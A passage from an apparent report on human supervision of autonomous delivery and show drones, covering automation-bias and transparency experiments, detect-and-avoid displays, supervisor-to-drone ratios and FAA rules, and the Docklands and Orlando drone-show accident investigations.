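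In 100 such missions, 80 recommendations would be right and 20 wrong. The fuller display would raise a student's score by leading the student to accept about three more of the 80 right recommendations, but the student would catch no more of the 20 wrong ones.

The researchers separate two things that can change a person's answers. Sensitivity is how well people tell good advice from bad, and bias is how readily they agree with either:

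**Sensitivity = z(share of good advice accepted) − z(share of bad advice accepted)**

**Bias = −½ × [z(share of good advice accepted) + z(share of bad advice accepted)]**

The function *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose one supervisor accepts 88% of good advice and 25% of bad, and another accepts 92% and 35%. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.8, so the second is no better at telling good advice from bad. But the first has a bias of −0.25 and the second −0.51, and a lower number means a stronger tendency to agree.

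The students' bias moved from −0.30 with the low-transparency display to −0.48 with the high-transparency display, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. In a second experiment, 88 students again accepted more good advice but did not reject more bad advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of their group's experiments and found that the fuller display improved sensitivity, made correct decisions faster, and lowered workload. It also increased trust and the tendency to agree with the advice. Sensitivity improved because people accepted good advice more often; their rejection of bad advice did not reliably improve. Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues (2021) had earlier found, with a similar vehicle task, that people given more information rejected less of the bad advice.

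The people in Mercado's experiment caught more bad plans than the students using the Recommender, perhaps because the errors were of a different kind. Mercado's software gave accurate reasons but went wrong because it lacked outside information, so a message about uncertainty could point to what was missing. The Recommender miscalculated and displayed the wrong results in a neat graph. A student had to compare the graph with the map to find the mistake, usually within 24 to 30 seconds. Mercado's software was also wrong more often, which gave people more reason to check it.

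The delivery drone could make either kind of error. It may have no information about a school sports day at site B, in which case a message such as "Site B not checked for people since take-off" could prompt the supervisor to look. If its camera function has instead classified the children as bushes, a clear explanation of the drone's choice might only make the supervisor more confident in that choice.

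### Confidence labels, extra detail and plain recommendations

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a test of whether labels showing the software's confidence help people decide when to check its recommendations. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions. About half saw a label on every recommendation saying that the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%.

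The students used the labels but did no better overall than the students without them. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of the bad advice and also more of the good. They also took longer and reported a higher workload. The labels indicated that something might be wrong but not what, so the students became more suspicious of all the advice.

The same article describes a more hopeful result from a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information made pilots less likely to follow bad advice about ice on their aircraft. There, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot who always rejected it would usually be correct. A drone that is right only 25% of the time when unsure should not divert by itself at all. For a drone that is right 60% or 90% of the time, the supervisor needs something to check, such as the camera image of the landing site.

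The display can also hide the extra detail until the supervisor asks for it. Tatasciore and colleagues tried this in both of their 2025 experiments, on the theory that people who choose to see information will read it more carefully. The students asked for the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and did so more often when a mission looked difficult. Being able to choose did not make them more accurate than having either display fixed. Twelve of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never opened the extra information.

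In the first experiment, some missions carried a larger deduction from a cash bonus, but the higher stakes affected neither how often students asked for more detail nor how accurate they were. Losing a few dollars is a weak substitute for the risk of hitting someone, but the result is still a reason not to put a safety warning behind a "more details" button.

The recommendation itself may discourage checking. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the recommendation's effect from that of the added information. They gave 142 students the vehicle task with and without a recommended choice, and divided them into three groups that saw no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount.

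Recommendations raised the students' accuracy from 85% to 89%. A student who followed every recommendation would have scored 82.5%, so people and software did better together than either did alone. But the students were slightly worse at noticing errors in the information when they also had a recommendation (93%, down from 94%). This drop is too small to justify removing the recommendations.

Extra information slowed students down, but a medium amount slowed them more than a large amount. They took 14.2 seconds over a correct decision with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with a medium amount and 15.7 seconds with a large amount. The medium display gave only the final scores. The large one used simple symbols to show how each score came about, so a student could check it without redoing the arithmetic. The time a supervisor needs therefore depends on how much work the information leaves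 them to do, as well as on how much information there is. In the delivery example, "predicted distance 120 metres, minimum 300" is longer than "predicted distance 120 metres", but quicker to use.

### Explanations from several drones at once

The vehicle task presents one decision at a time, but a supervisor with five drones may get two alerts in the same few seconds. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) tested explanations in that situation. Participants watched recordings of simulated search missions. Each recording lasted about 90 seconds and showed up to four drones on a map, with their camera views beside it.

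When Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed an early design to 26 students, 83% could not understand or check everything that happened at once. The researchers then shortened the messages and placed them beside each drone on the map. A larger box with reasons and camera images appeared only when the drone's confidence was low.

For the main study, they analysed answers from 78 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, none of whom had experience with drones. Each crowd worker watched one of five videos. Seven people with one to five years' experience of drones, including pilots and developers, watched all five. Afterwards, the crowd workers answered questions about what had happened and whether the drones had acted correctly:

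| Video | What the drones reported | What was really there | Average share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | No person | 23% |
| 2 | Mist | Mist | 62.5% |
| 3 | Mist and a person, with short explanations | Only the person | 39.5% |
| 4 | Mist and a person, with detailed explanations | Only the person | 32% |
| 5 | A change of route and a mechanical failure | Both | 49% |

The short explanations seemed to help people follow events. In the third video, 64% knew about both reports and what the drones had done in response, compared with 48% in the fourth. The crowd workers were spread over five videos, so this difference comes from only a few people and doesn't prove a pattern. It is consistent with their most common complaint, which was that things happened too fast and came up mostly in the videos with two events.

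Most people believed the drone even when it was wrong. In the first video, the drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Most crowd workers understood what the drone was doing and why, but few realised that its reason was false. Experience helped little, since five of the seven experienced participants also believed that a person was there. In the third video, only two of the seven noticed that there was no mist.

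Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment cannot establish this because every video contained explanations, so there was no comparison without them. The first two videos also differed in more than whether the drone was right, and a patch of mist may be easier to judge than a small shape on the ground. Ten of the crowd workers' comments about the first video mentioned trouble recognising objects in the camera view, and 81% of its viewers said they had looked at that view or wanted to. Some of them probably checked the view but could not tell whether the drone was right.

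An enlarged still image with a box around the supposed person might therefore help supervisors more than telling them to be more sceptical, which will not help if the picture is too small or blurred to show whether someone is there. When two events happened at once, only about 20% of viewers looked at both camera views, so the image also has to appear where the supervisor is already looking.

The rule that a drone gives more detail only when its confidence is low also has a weakness. In the third video, the drone was confident about mist that did not exist, so it gave the short explanation. A supervisor would therefore have the least information to check the drone's judgment when it was confidently wrong. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend weighing the consequences of an action as well as the drone's confidence. The delivery drone would then show an image of the landing site however confident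 the software was.

One alert worked well in the fifth video, where a drone could not land safely and sent a request for help. Its status changed to "Needs Human Control" and a picture of a hand controller blinked beside it. Six of the seven experienced participants noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. The alert named a specific action and appeared only in an emergency.

### Traffic displays that suggest a manoeuvre

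Experiments had a more direct influence on what remote pilots see when another aircraft comes close. The pilot tries to stay "well clear", which means keeping the other aircraft outside a defined volume of space around the drone. An informative display shows where the traffic is, and the pilot works out a response. A suggestive display also marks which manoeuvres are safe or unsafe, usually with coloured bands around a compass ring and along an altitude scale. For example, a band from north to east shows that turning to any heading in that range would bring the aircraft too close.

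NASA ran a series of simulations to compare displays that give drone pilots guidance on manoeuvres. In an early one, reported in *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots* (Rorie and Fern, 2015), nine active drone pilots used four displays with different amounts of guidance. They spent the least time carrying out a manoeuvre when the guidance was integrated into the display.

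A year later, Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016) reported a larger test in *Piloted "well clear" performance evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems with suggestive guidance*. Sixteen drone pilots each flew with four displays. Half the pilots saw the exact positions of other aircraft, while the other half saw positions with errors similar to those in flight tests. Pilots lost well clear significantly less often with the displays that had heading and altitude bands. When they did lose it, the other aircraft stayed too close for less time and came less far inside the protected space.

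The sensor errors made no difference to how often pilots lost well clear or how badly. With only eight pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and Mueller and colleagues described the errors as modest. A much worse sensor could put the bands in the wrong places, which might be more dangerous than having no bands.

The pilots' opinions agreed with their performance this time. In *UAS Pilot Evaluations of Suggestive Guidance on Detect-and-Avoid Displays*, Monk and Roberts report that pilots clearly preferred the bands to an information-only display.

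According to Fern, NASA ran this research mainly to help a committee of RTCA, a US aviation standards organisation, determine the minimum requirements for a detect-and-avoid display. Mueller and colleagues recommended bands. By 2020, NASA's list of the minimum information a pilot needs included aids for resolving conflicts, as well as the position, speed and direction of other aircraft. ACAS Xu, a later detect-and-avoid standard, also uses bands. Its horizontal guidance consists of 13 bands, each 15 degrees wide.

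Bands work better than traffic information alone for a pilot who has to choose a manoeuvre, and the evidence for this is good despite the small groups. This work is about as close as research on drone displays has come to settling what a screen must show. The participants were drone pilots, the researchers measured how close the aircraft came to other traffic, and a committee was waiting for the results. None of the transparency experiments combines all three of these features.

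The guidance could still be improved, and Monk and Roberts, in *Maintain and Regain Well Clear*, went on to compare different arrangements of bands, including green ones for safe directions. Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, asked remote pilots to compare bands with guidance that proposes a route.

However, the NASA result only partly applies to the delivery drone, because NASA's pilots chose the manoeuvre themselves, while the delivery drone turns before its supervisor has read the alert. In simulations with an early version of ACAS Xu, pilots took about 17 seconds on average to respond to the guidance, including the time to coordinate with air traffic control. The delivery drone has only about 20 seconds to act. Even with an excellent display, a supervisor who was looking at another drone when the alert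 came would have too little margin.

Heading bands would also be useless to a supervisor who can only cancel the diversion or pick another site. The same principle could apply to those choices, with the map marking unsafe landing sites in red, and "cancel" too while the original route remained unsafe. This would need testing before anyone assumed it worked as well as NASA's bands, but the test would be fairly simple to run.

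### Students in a laboratory and supervisors on a shift

Most participants in the newer experiments were students who learned the task that day, and practice mattered. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display gave no advantage to students who used it in the first block of missions, but it gave a medium-sized advantage (*d* = 0.63 for accepting good advice) to those who used it in the last block. A supervisor who sees the same display every day might therefore gain more from it than the average participant did.

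Studies in other industries provide some support for this. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites studies with experts in automated driving, nuclear plant control and ship navigation, and reports that they generally found better performance with more transparent automation. The shipping study, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, tested 34 nautical navigators with a system for avoiding collisions and groundings.

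The error rate in these experiments is a bigger problem than the choice of participants. In 150 missions, a student working with the 80% reliable Recommender met 30 bad recommendations, and learned after every mission whether the advice had been right. If one drone diversion in 1,000 were wrong and a supervisor saw ten diversions a shift, the supervisor would meet a bad one about once every 100 shifts, and might never find out that it was bad. People who expect an error every few minutes have more reason to keep checking than this supervisor does, so the experiments probably underestimate automation bias in a reliable fleet.

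The experiments also lasted no more than about two and a half hours, and participants had to make a decision about every half minute. None of them reproduces the sixth hour of a quiet night shift, when an alert has to regain the attention of a supervisor who has had nothing to do. The results are therefore better evidence of how supervisors interpret what is on a screen than of whether they will be watching it when an alert appears.

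Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's drones used an image-recognition program from the 2010s. A current one should mistake fewer objects for people, but supervisors would be less ready for the rarer mistakes that remained. The displays in all these experiments also showed the same kind of information in the same place each time. A language model's explanations are less consistent, so an operator that wanted to use them should test them with deliberately wrong advice before trusting them in an emergency.

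Supervisors can learn some of what they need to know about the software before the shift. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between simulated ships. Those who learned beforehand which factors the aid used followed its advice more often and performed better. In a second experiment, showing confidence estimates during the task brought no benefit. If the delivery drone's supervisor knows from training that the software cannot detect overhead wires, they don't need a message about it during the diversion and would know to look for wires at site B.

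Following advice more often helps only while the advice is mostly good, so an operator also needs to know how many bad diversions its supervisors catch. It could find out by occasionally adding a simulated drone with a bad proposed landing site to a normal shift. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. This would test professionals at their usual desks, in the sixth hour of a shift as well as the first, and an authority could ask to see the results.

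## How many drones one person can supervise

Simulated emergencies could also help an operator decide how many drones to assign to each supervisor. Aviation has no rigorous, systematic method for setting this ratio, Inside Unmanned Systems reported when NASA hired the company Aptima to help develop one. Estimates from studies range from about four to 100 aircraft per person, largely because the participants had very different tasks.

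### Fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of the largest number of drones one person can control. Researchers calculate it from how long a drone stays active and how long a person spends dealing with it, according to *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets. A common version uses neglect time, which is how long a drone can fly acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the supervisor needs to help it:

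**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Suppose a delivery drone can fly for 600 seconds by itself and then needs 30 seconds of help. In those 600 seconds the supervisor could help 20 other drones, so the fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, is 21.

The 30 seconds include only the time spent helping the drone. The drone may also have to wait while the supervisor finishes with another one, and the supervisor then has to find it on the map and work out what it is doing. If this adds 90 seconds, the interaction time becomes 120 seconds and the fan-out drops to 6. A manufacturer that timed only the commands could therefore advertise 21 drones per person when a supervisor could handle only 6.

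A better display could recover some of the difference. According to *FleetScape*, many existing displays split information about a fleet between camera feeds, data panels and flat maps, which the supervisor has to piece together. If a clearer display cut the extra 90 seconds to 30, the fan-out would rise from 6 to 11.

Fan-out is a poor basis for staffing a control room because it leaves the supervisor no spare time. A supervisor with 21 drones that each needed 30 seconds of help every 630 seconds would be busy for the whole shift.

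### When several drones need help at once

The calculation also assumes that the drones need help at different times. If a sudden storm made all 21 need help at once, the last would wait 600 seconds while the supervisor dealt with the other 20. With six drones needing 120 seconds each, the last would also wait 600 seconds. This wait always equals the neglect time, because the formula includes just enough other drones to fill that time.

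Leaving a drone alone for ten minutes might be acceptable on a calm day, but a storm shortens that time. If it fell to two minutes, the fan-out would drop from 6 to 2 and the supervisor would have four drones too many, even though the average workload for the month would barely change.

Some systems avoid the queue by letting the supervisor send one command to the whole fleet. "Pause all deliveries" takes as long to issue for 60 drones as for six. But the command doesn't choose a landing site for each drone already in the air. Unless the software does, the supervisor has to choose the sites one by one, which brings back the queue.

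A loss of communications is worse in one respect, because the supervisor cannot help any of the drones until the link comes back. The supervisor may then have to check the whole fleet at once, with some drones on the ground and others low on battery.

### A queue of radio calls

In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler (2025) calculated how such queues grow. In their NASA model, one remote pilot makes the radio calls to air traffic control for 4 to 12 air taxis near San Francisco. A northbound flight needs seven calls. They simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each number of aircraft, with the pilot taking the calls in order.

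The average wait depends on utilisation, the share of time the pilot is busy:

**Average wait = average call length × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)**

As utilisation approaches 100%, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows very quickly:

| Aircraft | Utilisation | Average wait | Longest queue, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds | 2.9 calls |
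| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds | 5.3 calls |

Tripling the number of aircraft made the wait almost ten times as long. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which people performed worse when they were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. Six to ten aircraft would keep the pilot within that range, although Saephan and Sadler caution that the range may not apply to this kind of work.

Utilisation can also make a difficult shift look easy. Among simulations with the same number of aircraft, those with the lowest utilisation often had calls in tight bunches with long gaps between them. Their longest queues were often longer than those in simulations with moderate utilisation. An authority that saw only average utilisation would think these pilots had the most time to spare.

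The model is optimistic because it leaves out the time a pilot needs to switch between aircraft. With 12 aircraft, the average call lasts 13.8 seconds, so adding 3.5 seconds per call for switching would use up all the pilot's spare time, and the queue would keep growing.

The call lengths came from an earlier simulation with 12 licensed pilots. The pilots rated their workload near the top of the scale when handling 12 aircraft, and mistakes such as using the wrong callsign were common even with four.

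The range of six to ten doesn't apply to delivery drones, which may need few or no radio calls. Commercial UAV News reported that research presented to a NASA working group in 2025 identified communication demands, not the number of drones, as the main source of workload. In Saephan and Sadler's model, communication demands rise with the number of aircraft because each aircraft adds its own calls. A design that needed one call per flight instead of seven would let the same pilot handle far more aircraft.

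Tests at NASA's Langley Research Center produced a lower number. According to Aerospace America, a consultant who attended the presentation took the researchers to mean that more than four aircraft would be a problem. NASA researcher Politowicz cautioned that the results might not apply to all drone operations and that the limit depends on what the person has to do.

### Wing's pilots and 76 drones

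*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested much larger numbers with the delivery company Wing. Six of Wing's pilots supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth. They had about 27 or 31 drones in the air on average in one hour-long trial, and about 76 in a second trial later that day. Each hour included one encounter with a crewed aircraft, then two encounters close together, then a change to bad weather.

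The researchers estimated workload from sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. Workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the trials. The pilots also showed good to very good situational awareness.

Adams and colleagues had expected little difference. A conventional model adds the same workload for every drone, but they argued that someone who is mainly watching can scan a larger group efficiently. They used this formula instead:

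**Workload = a × (1 + 0.5 × ln *n*)**

Here *a* is the workload from one drone, *n* is the number of drones and ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 30 drones to 76 raises the result by only 17%, whereas the conventional model would more than double it. Even so, the full model predicted average scores of 78 and 92 in the two trials, on a scale where 60 or more means overload. The pilots' measured workload was much lower, so this model isn't ready to be used for setting limits.

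The researchers conclude that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance. That claim is too strong for a trial with six people, which could easily miss a real difference. Every pilot also supervised the larger fleet after an hour's practice with the smaller one.

More importantly, the pilots had little to do for individual drones. Wing's aircraft respond to unexpected events without human help, and the researchers designed the encounters so that nobody would need to pause deliveries. The trial is good evidence that trained people can monitor 76 drones that operate on their own, but much weaker evidence of how many they could manage if the drones needed their help.

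Only the weather change required action, and the pilots knew around when to expect a new report. Even so, a few had not paused deliveries when the researchers questioned them roughly two minutes after the report arrived, and again at roughly six minutes, probably because they hadn't noticed it. The report was plain text on a slide, standing in for Wing's usual weather tools, so the display may be much of the reason they missed it. But because one pilot was responsible for the whole fleet, one missed report left every drone flying in weather that should have stopped new deliveries.

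### A hundred robots in the field

The largest field trials come from military research, where the problem of supervision is similar. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex engineering and operations, describes two programmes at DARPA, the US defence research agency. In CODE, a single commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. OFFSET planned for teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. In its field studies, one person could supervise 100 robots, but the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

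Adams also worked on the OFFSET research, and chose the 0.5 in the formula for Wing using that research and results from ASSURE (2021), a university research centre that works for the FAA. The two sets of results are compatible because a commander directing a mixed team has more decisions to make than a pilot watching delivery drones fly themselves.

A swarm can also often finish its mission after losing a few robots, but a delivery company cannot accept such losses over a town. Its supervisors have to notice when a single drone is about to land on a playground, which is a higher standard than keeping 100 robots moving.

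| Evidence | Aircraft per person | The person's job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langley tests, in Aerospace America | 4 | Remote supervision | A consultant understood that more would be a problem |
| Saephan and Sadler's model | 6 to 10 | Making radio calls for air taxis | Busy 40% to 70% of the time |
| Adams and colleagues' simulation | About 76 | Watching automated deliveries | Normal workload; a few pilots slow to notice a weather change |
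| OFFSET field trials, in *GURU* | 100 | Supervising a mixed team of robots | Possible, with repeated overload |

These numbers rise as each aircraft needs less attention. They do not reflect different levels of caution, so an authority has no basis for picking a number in the middle.

### Sharing drones between supervisors

Several supervisors can share a fleet, an arrangement researchers call "m:N", for *m* people and *N* aircraft. Sharing shortens waits because a drone waits only when every supervisor is busy. In Saephan and Sadler's model, a drone that needs help waits 56 seconds on average for a pilot who supervises 12 aircraft. If two pilots shared 24 aircraft, each would be just as busy, but the average wait would fall to about 25 seconds, according to the standard formula for a queue with two servers.

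This assumes that either pilot can take over any aircraft immediately, but the new pilot has to learn where the drone is, why it needs help and what the first supervisor has tried. Handovers at take-off or landing, or after a mechanical failure, can themselves cause too much workload, according to Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*.

NASA tested whether automation can help people manage this workload, in *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022). *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures* asked ten drone experts how they preferred to allocate tasks in a simulated delivery job, and looked at the possible effects of trust and self-confidence. In a storm, for example, a self-confident supervisor might keep a drone too long before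 asking for help.

One sensible design would automatically offer a drone to a colleague once it had waited a set time for its supervisor. The offer would include a short summary, such as "Landing at site B, 12% battery, people nearby". The first supervisor would stay responsible until the colleague accepted, and the system would record the time of acceptance. Otherwise, each supervisor might believe the other had the drone, and an investigator could not tell who was right.

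Sharing works less well when the whole fleet has the same problem. If a storm covers the city, both supervisors have a queue and neither can help the other. An operator would need a reserve of trained people, or drones that can all land safely without human help.

### The ratios that authorities allow

In the US, the FAA's *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* (2021), part of Part 107, prohibits anyone from acting as remote pilot for more than one small drone at a time. A company needs a waiver to have one pilot fly several.

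Larger delivery services use Part 135, the rules for air carriers. By November 2024, five US companies had Part 135 certification for package deliveries in which pilots share responsibility for a larger number of drones, according to Saephan and Sadler. The approvals covered small drones in limited areas. The number of drones per pilot at each company isn't given, and it would mean little without the operating conditions, because twenty drones on fixed routes over farmland could be easier to supervise than five near a hospital.

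Under § 108.210(b) of the proposed Part 108, a flight coordinator could manage only as many drones as that person can handle safely in normal and emergency conditions, according to Nilsson's *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, so the limit would not be the same for everyone. Including emergencies is useful because it would let the FAA reject a ratio that works only while nothing goes wrong. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reported that the agency would make case-by-case assessments of plans to fly multiple drones.

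Pilot Institute explains that § 108.720 would also require the manufacturer to state a ratio of drones to flight coordinators in its manual. A manufacturer knows how often its drones need human help in tests, but not how many helicopters fly near a customer's routes or how experienced the customer's staff are. It also has a commercial reason to publish a high number. The FAA should therefore treat the manual's ratio as a maximum and expect many operators to stay below it.

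Commentators read the proposal slightly differently. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* argues that it would allow one person to oversee a fleet in some settings but return to one drone per person in others. In Pilot Institute's list of permits, only recreational flights are limited to one aircraft.

The other permits limit the operator's active fleet to 100 drones for package delivery, 25 for aerial surveys and 10 for agriculture. These are not limits per person. A delivery company could have 100 drones in the air under a single permit, and whether it needed two flight coordinators or 20 would depend on § 108.210(b).

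### Whether to fix the ratio

A fixed ratio of drones to supervisors is easy to enforce because an inspector can check compliance within a minute by counting the drones on each screen. It also prevents a company from using a year with few incidents to argue for fewer staff. The worst events are rare, so a company may have no data on them when it asks to double its ratio.

The argument against setting one limit on drones per supervisor is that the same number can be too high for one drone and needlessly low for another. Adams and colleagues argue that the ratio of drones to supervisors is unlikely to be what drives performance with highly automated drones, and *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025) also questions whether it is. Saephan and Sadler report that a NASA working group similarly suggested that workload depends on how many exceptions need a person. A low limit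 may even do harm by leaving a supervisor with too little to do.

However, the number of exceptions depends on the number of drones. If each drone has the same chance of a fault, twice as many drones will produce twice as many faults on average. Wing's interest in the question also deserves some weight, since the company would save money if each person could supervise more drones, and the study aimed to inform the FAA.

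Basing a limit on average demand would be dangerous. If a drone needs two minutes of help every 50 flight hours, its fan-out is 1,501, but one person should not supervise that many drones, because a single storm or faulty software update could affect them all.

The better rule is a fixed limit for each operation, based on the heaviest workload its supervisors have shown they can handle. An operator might start with 10 drones per person. To move to 15, it would have to show in realistic exercises that when 15 drones met a storm or lost their links at once, every drone got help in time or landed safely without it. Inspectors would still have a number to check, and companies with better automation could qualify for a higher limit.

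### What an authority would need to measure

To check such a limit, an authority would need these measurements from each operator:

- how many drones each supervisor had at every moment, including during breaks and handovers
- how often drones asked for help, and the largest number that asked within the same minute
- how long each drone waited, how long the supervisor took to understand the problem and act, and how much time the drone had
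- which alerts nobody answered, and which simulated emergencies supervisors missed
- how long the supervisor had been on duty

The last item matters because Adams and colleagues' trials lasted an hour each, while Part 108 would allow working days of up to 14 hours, according to Pilot Institute. The longest waits deserve more attention than the average because an average can hide them. If 999 drones wait five seconds and one waits ten minutes, the average is still under six seconds.

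Part 108's monthly reports would supply only some of this information. Manufacturers would also keep flight data for at least two years. That data might show when a drone requested help and when a command arrived, but the number of other drones the supervisor was handling at that moment has to come from the control station.

An authority could also use these records to test whether drones tend to need help at the same time. Suppose a supervisor has 20 drones, and each needs two minutes of help every 50 hours. If the requests were unrelated, about 20 out of 1,500 would arrive while the supervisor was still busy with another. If 200 did, the drones would probably have a common problem, such as the weather, a weak radio network or the same software fault, and the operator would have to fix it or assign fewer drones to each supervisor.

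## What accident investigations found in displays and records

On 14 July 2023, one supervisor was overseeing 500 drones in Melbourne when strong wind hit them all just after they took off for a light show at Docklands. Within three minutes the control station had lost contact with almost 400 of them, and 427 ended up in the harbour. The wind was far above the drones' limit, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025).

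Show drones follow preprogrammed paths, so they make fewer decisions than the delivery drone does. But their supervisor also depends on a screen to understand what a fleet is doing, and the records of this accident are unusually good.

### The wind reading at Docklands

The drones could fly safely in winds of up to 8 metres a second. They flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding each other, so a drone blown out of place could hit its neighbour.

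Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured a wind speed of 7 metres a second on the ground. The supervisor said the wind would probably be stronger higher up, but launched without measuring it there.

Soon after take-off, the control station's screen showed an estimate of the wind speed. The software calculated it from the drones' tilt, motor speed and position, and displayed the highest figure in the top right corner. About 20 seconds after the launch command, that figure was 9.9 metres a second. It rose to 18.5, more than twice the limit, as the drones moved out over the harbour.

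Neither the supervisor nor the copilot knew the figure was there, and no alarm or message appeared when the wind passed the limit. The supervisor later told investigators that seeing the figure would probably have been reason enough to end the show.

The screen also showed errors for individual drones. Red errors called for immediate action, orange ones meant that a drone should return by itself, and blue ones needed only monitoring. A drone that was out of position got a blue error, which is reasonable for one drone because it might drift back into place. But when the wind figure reached 9.9, 85 drones had errors, and all 20 whose error type was visible were out of position. So many errors at once suggested a common cause, but the software had no message for that. The crew did not connect the errors with the wind. A message such as "85 drones have errors; wind 9.9, limit 8" might have helped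 them do so.

### Why the crew did not know their own screen

The manufacturer, Damoda, had added the wind figure in a new version of its software a few months earlier. The operator's pilots had received formal training on the previous version but learned the new one through practice flights. At least one of their colleagues knew about the figure. The operator tested its pilots' skills regularly, but the tests could be two years apart, and a software update did not trigger a new test.

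The operator had also introduced the option of sending up a single drone first to test the wind. It described this option in a wind plan attached to the event paperwork but did not add it to the checklists that crews used. The supervisor knew about the plan but not the new option.

There was little time to discover either. A boat's mast stood in the drones' way, and moving the show to avoid it took 18 of the last 30 minutes. The ATSB estimated that someone familiar with the procedure and the site could have done it in about five. The port authority had closed the harbour to boats for only 15 minutes, and the client and the operator's new chief executive were waiting to see the show.

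The ATSB classed the missing alert as a safety issue but did not count it as a cause of the accident, because it could not determine whether an alert would have drawn the crew's attention to both the wind figure and the problem. That judgement is cautious, since someone who had never noticed the figure in the corner would still understand a message reading "Wind above limit".

### A command that arrived but did not work

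About a minute and a half after launch, the supervisor ordered the drones to hold their position. The first command failed because the supervisor had not selected any drones. The second, five seconds later, reached every drone still in contact. The motors were not powerful enough to hold position in that wind, and most of the drones sank into the water.

Most of the drones were still marked "L", for "loiter", on the screen when the control station lost contact with them. The letter showed each drone's mode but not whether the drone was holding its position. A delivery drone's screen could mislead its supervisor in the same way. It might still show "Diverting to site B" while a headwind kept the drone from getting any closer, so the supervisor also needs to see whether the distance to site B is falling.

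The supervisor had few good alternatives by then. Bringing the whole fleet back at once would probably have caused more collisions, and a command to land would have put the drones in the harbour. The copilot used a hand controller to shut down one drone that had flown away.

The best chance to stop the show came during the first minute, when the drones were still above the launch site. The operator has since added several points in the launch sequence where the crew decides whether to continue, and it now flies single drones to test the wind.

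### What the Docklands recordings could prove

The supervisor had started recording the control station's screen, with sound, 50 minutes before launch. Investigators used the recording to plot the wind figure every five seconds. It showed no unexplained commands, so they ruled out a takeover of the fleet. They also ruled out that someone had fed the drones false satellite positions, because the positions on the screen matched footage from security cameras.

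Moving the show had raised its maximum height to 126 metres, above the 120 metres that the operator's approval allowed. The sound recording showed that the supervisor noticed this and that a colleague on the phone called it a minor breach. A flight log would not have captured this, and an inspector with only the flight path might have taken the breach for a mistake.

The recording contained only what was on the screen. A status window covered the map for part of the flight, hiding the drones' positions, and many of the errors never appeared on the screen. The ATSB could not determine how high the drones went or whether any left the safety zone around the show.

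The operator could download logs only from drones that had stayed out of the water, at most 73 of the 500. The logs that could have been most useful for understanding the descent were therefore the least likely to be recovered. Damoda analysed the recovered logs together with those from the control station. It found that motors had run at full power and drones had tilted by up to 53 degrees, and concluded that the wind had exceeded the drones' capability.

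Damoda had an interest in that conclusion, because it would have been responsible for a fault in the drones. But weather observations from Essendon Airport, about 11 kilometres away, provide some independent support. Gusts there reached 13 to 15 metres a second that evening.

### Green lights before the Orlando show

On 21 December 2024, a drone from another 500-drone show hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. He needed open-heart surgery. The early facts come from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The NTSB published its final report on 15 September 2026.

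According to the preliminary report, about five drones did not accept their launch data shortly before the show. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and then restarted the whole fleet. Every drone showed green except two, which the crew removed. But nobody had sent the drones the file with their final flight paths. They rose in uneven layers, then collided as they moved into their first picture.

A green light apparently meant that a drone was ready to fly, even if it had the wrong flight path. Before take-off, the control station could use the hash functions that can protect a decision record to check the file on each drone against the approved plan, and block the launch if any file differed.

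The show was also 59 feet out of position, closer to the spectators, according to the final report cited in FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) reported that the software contained an incorrect centre point, and that the NTSB blamed poor oversight as well as configuration errors.

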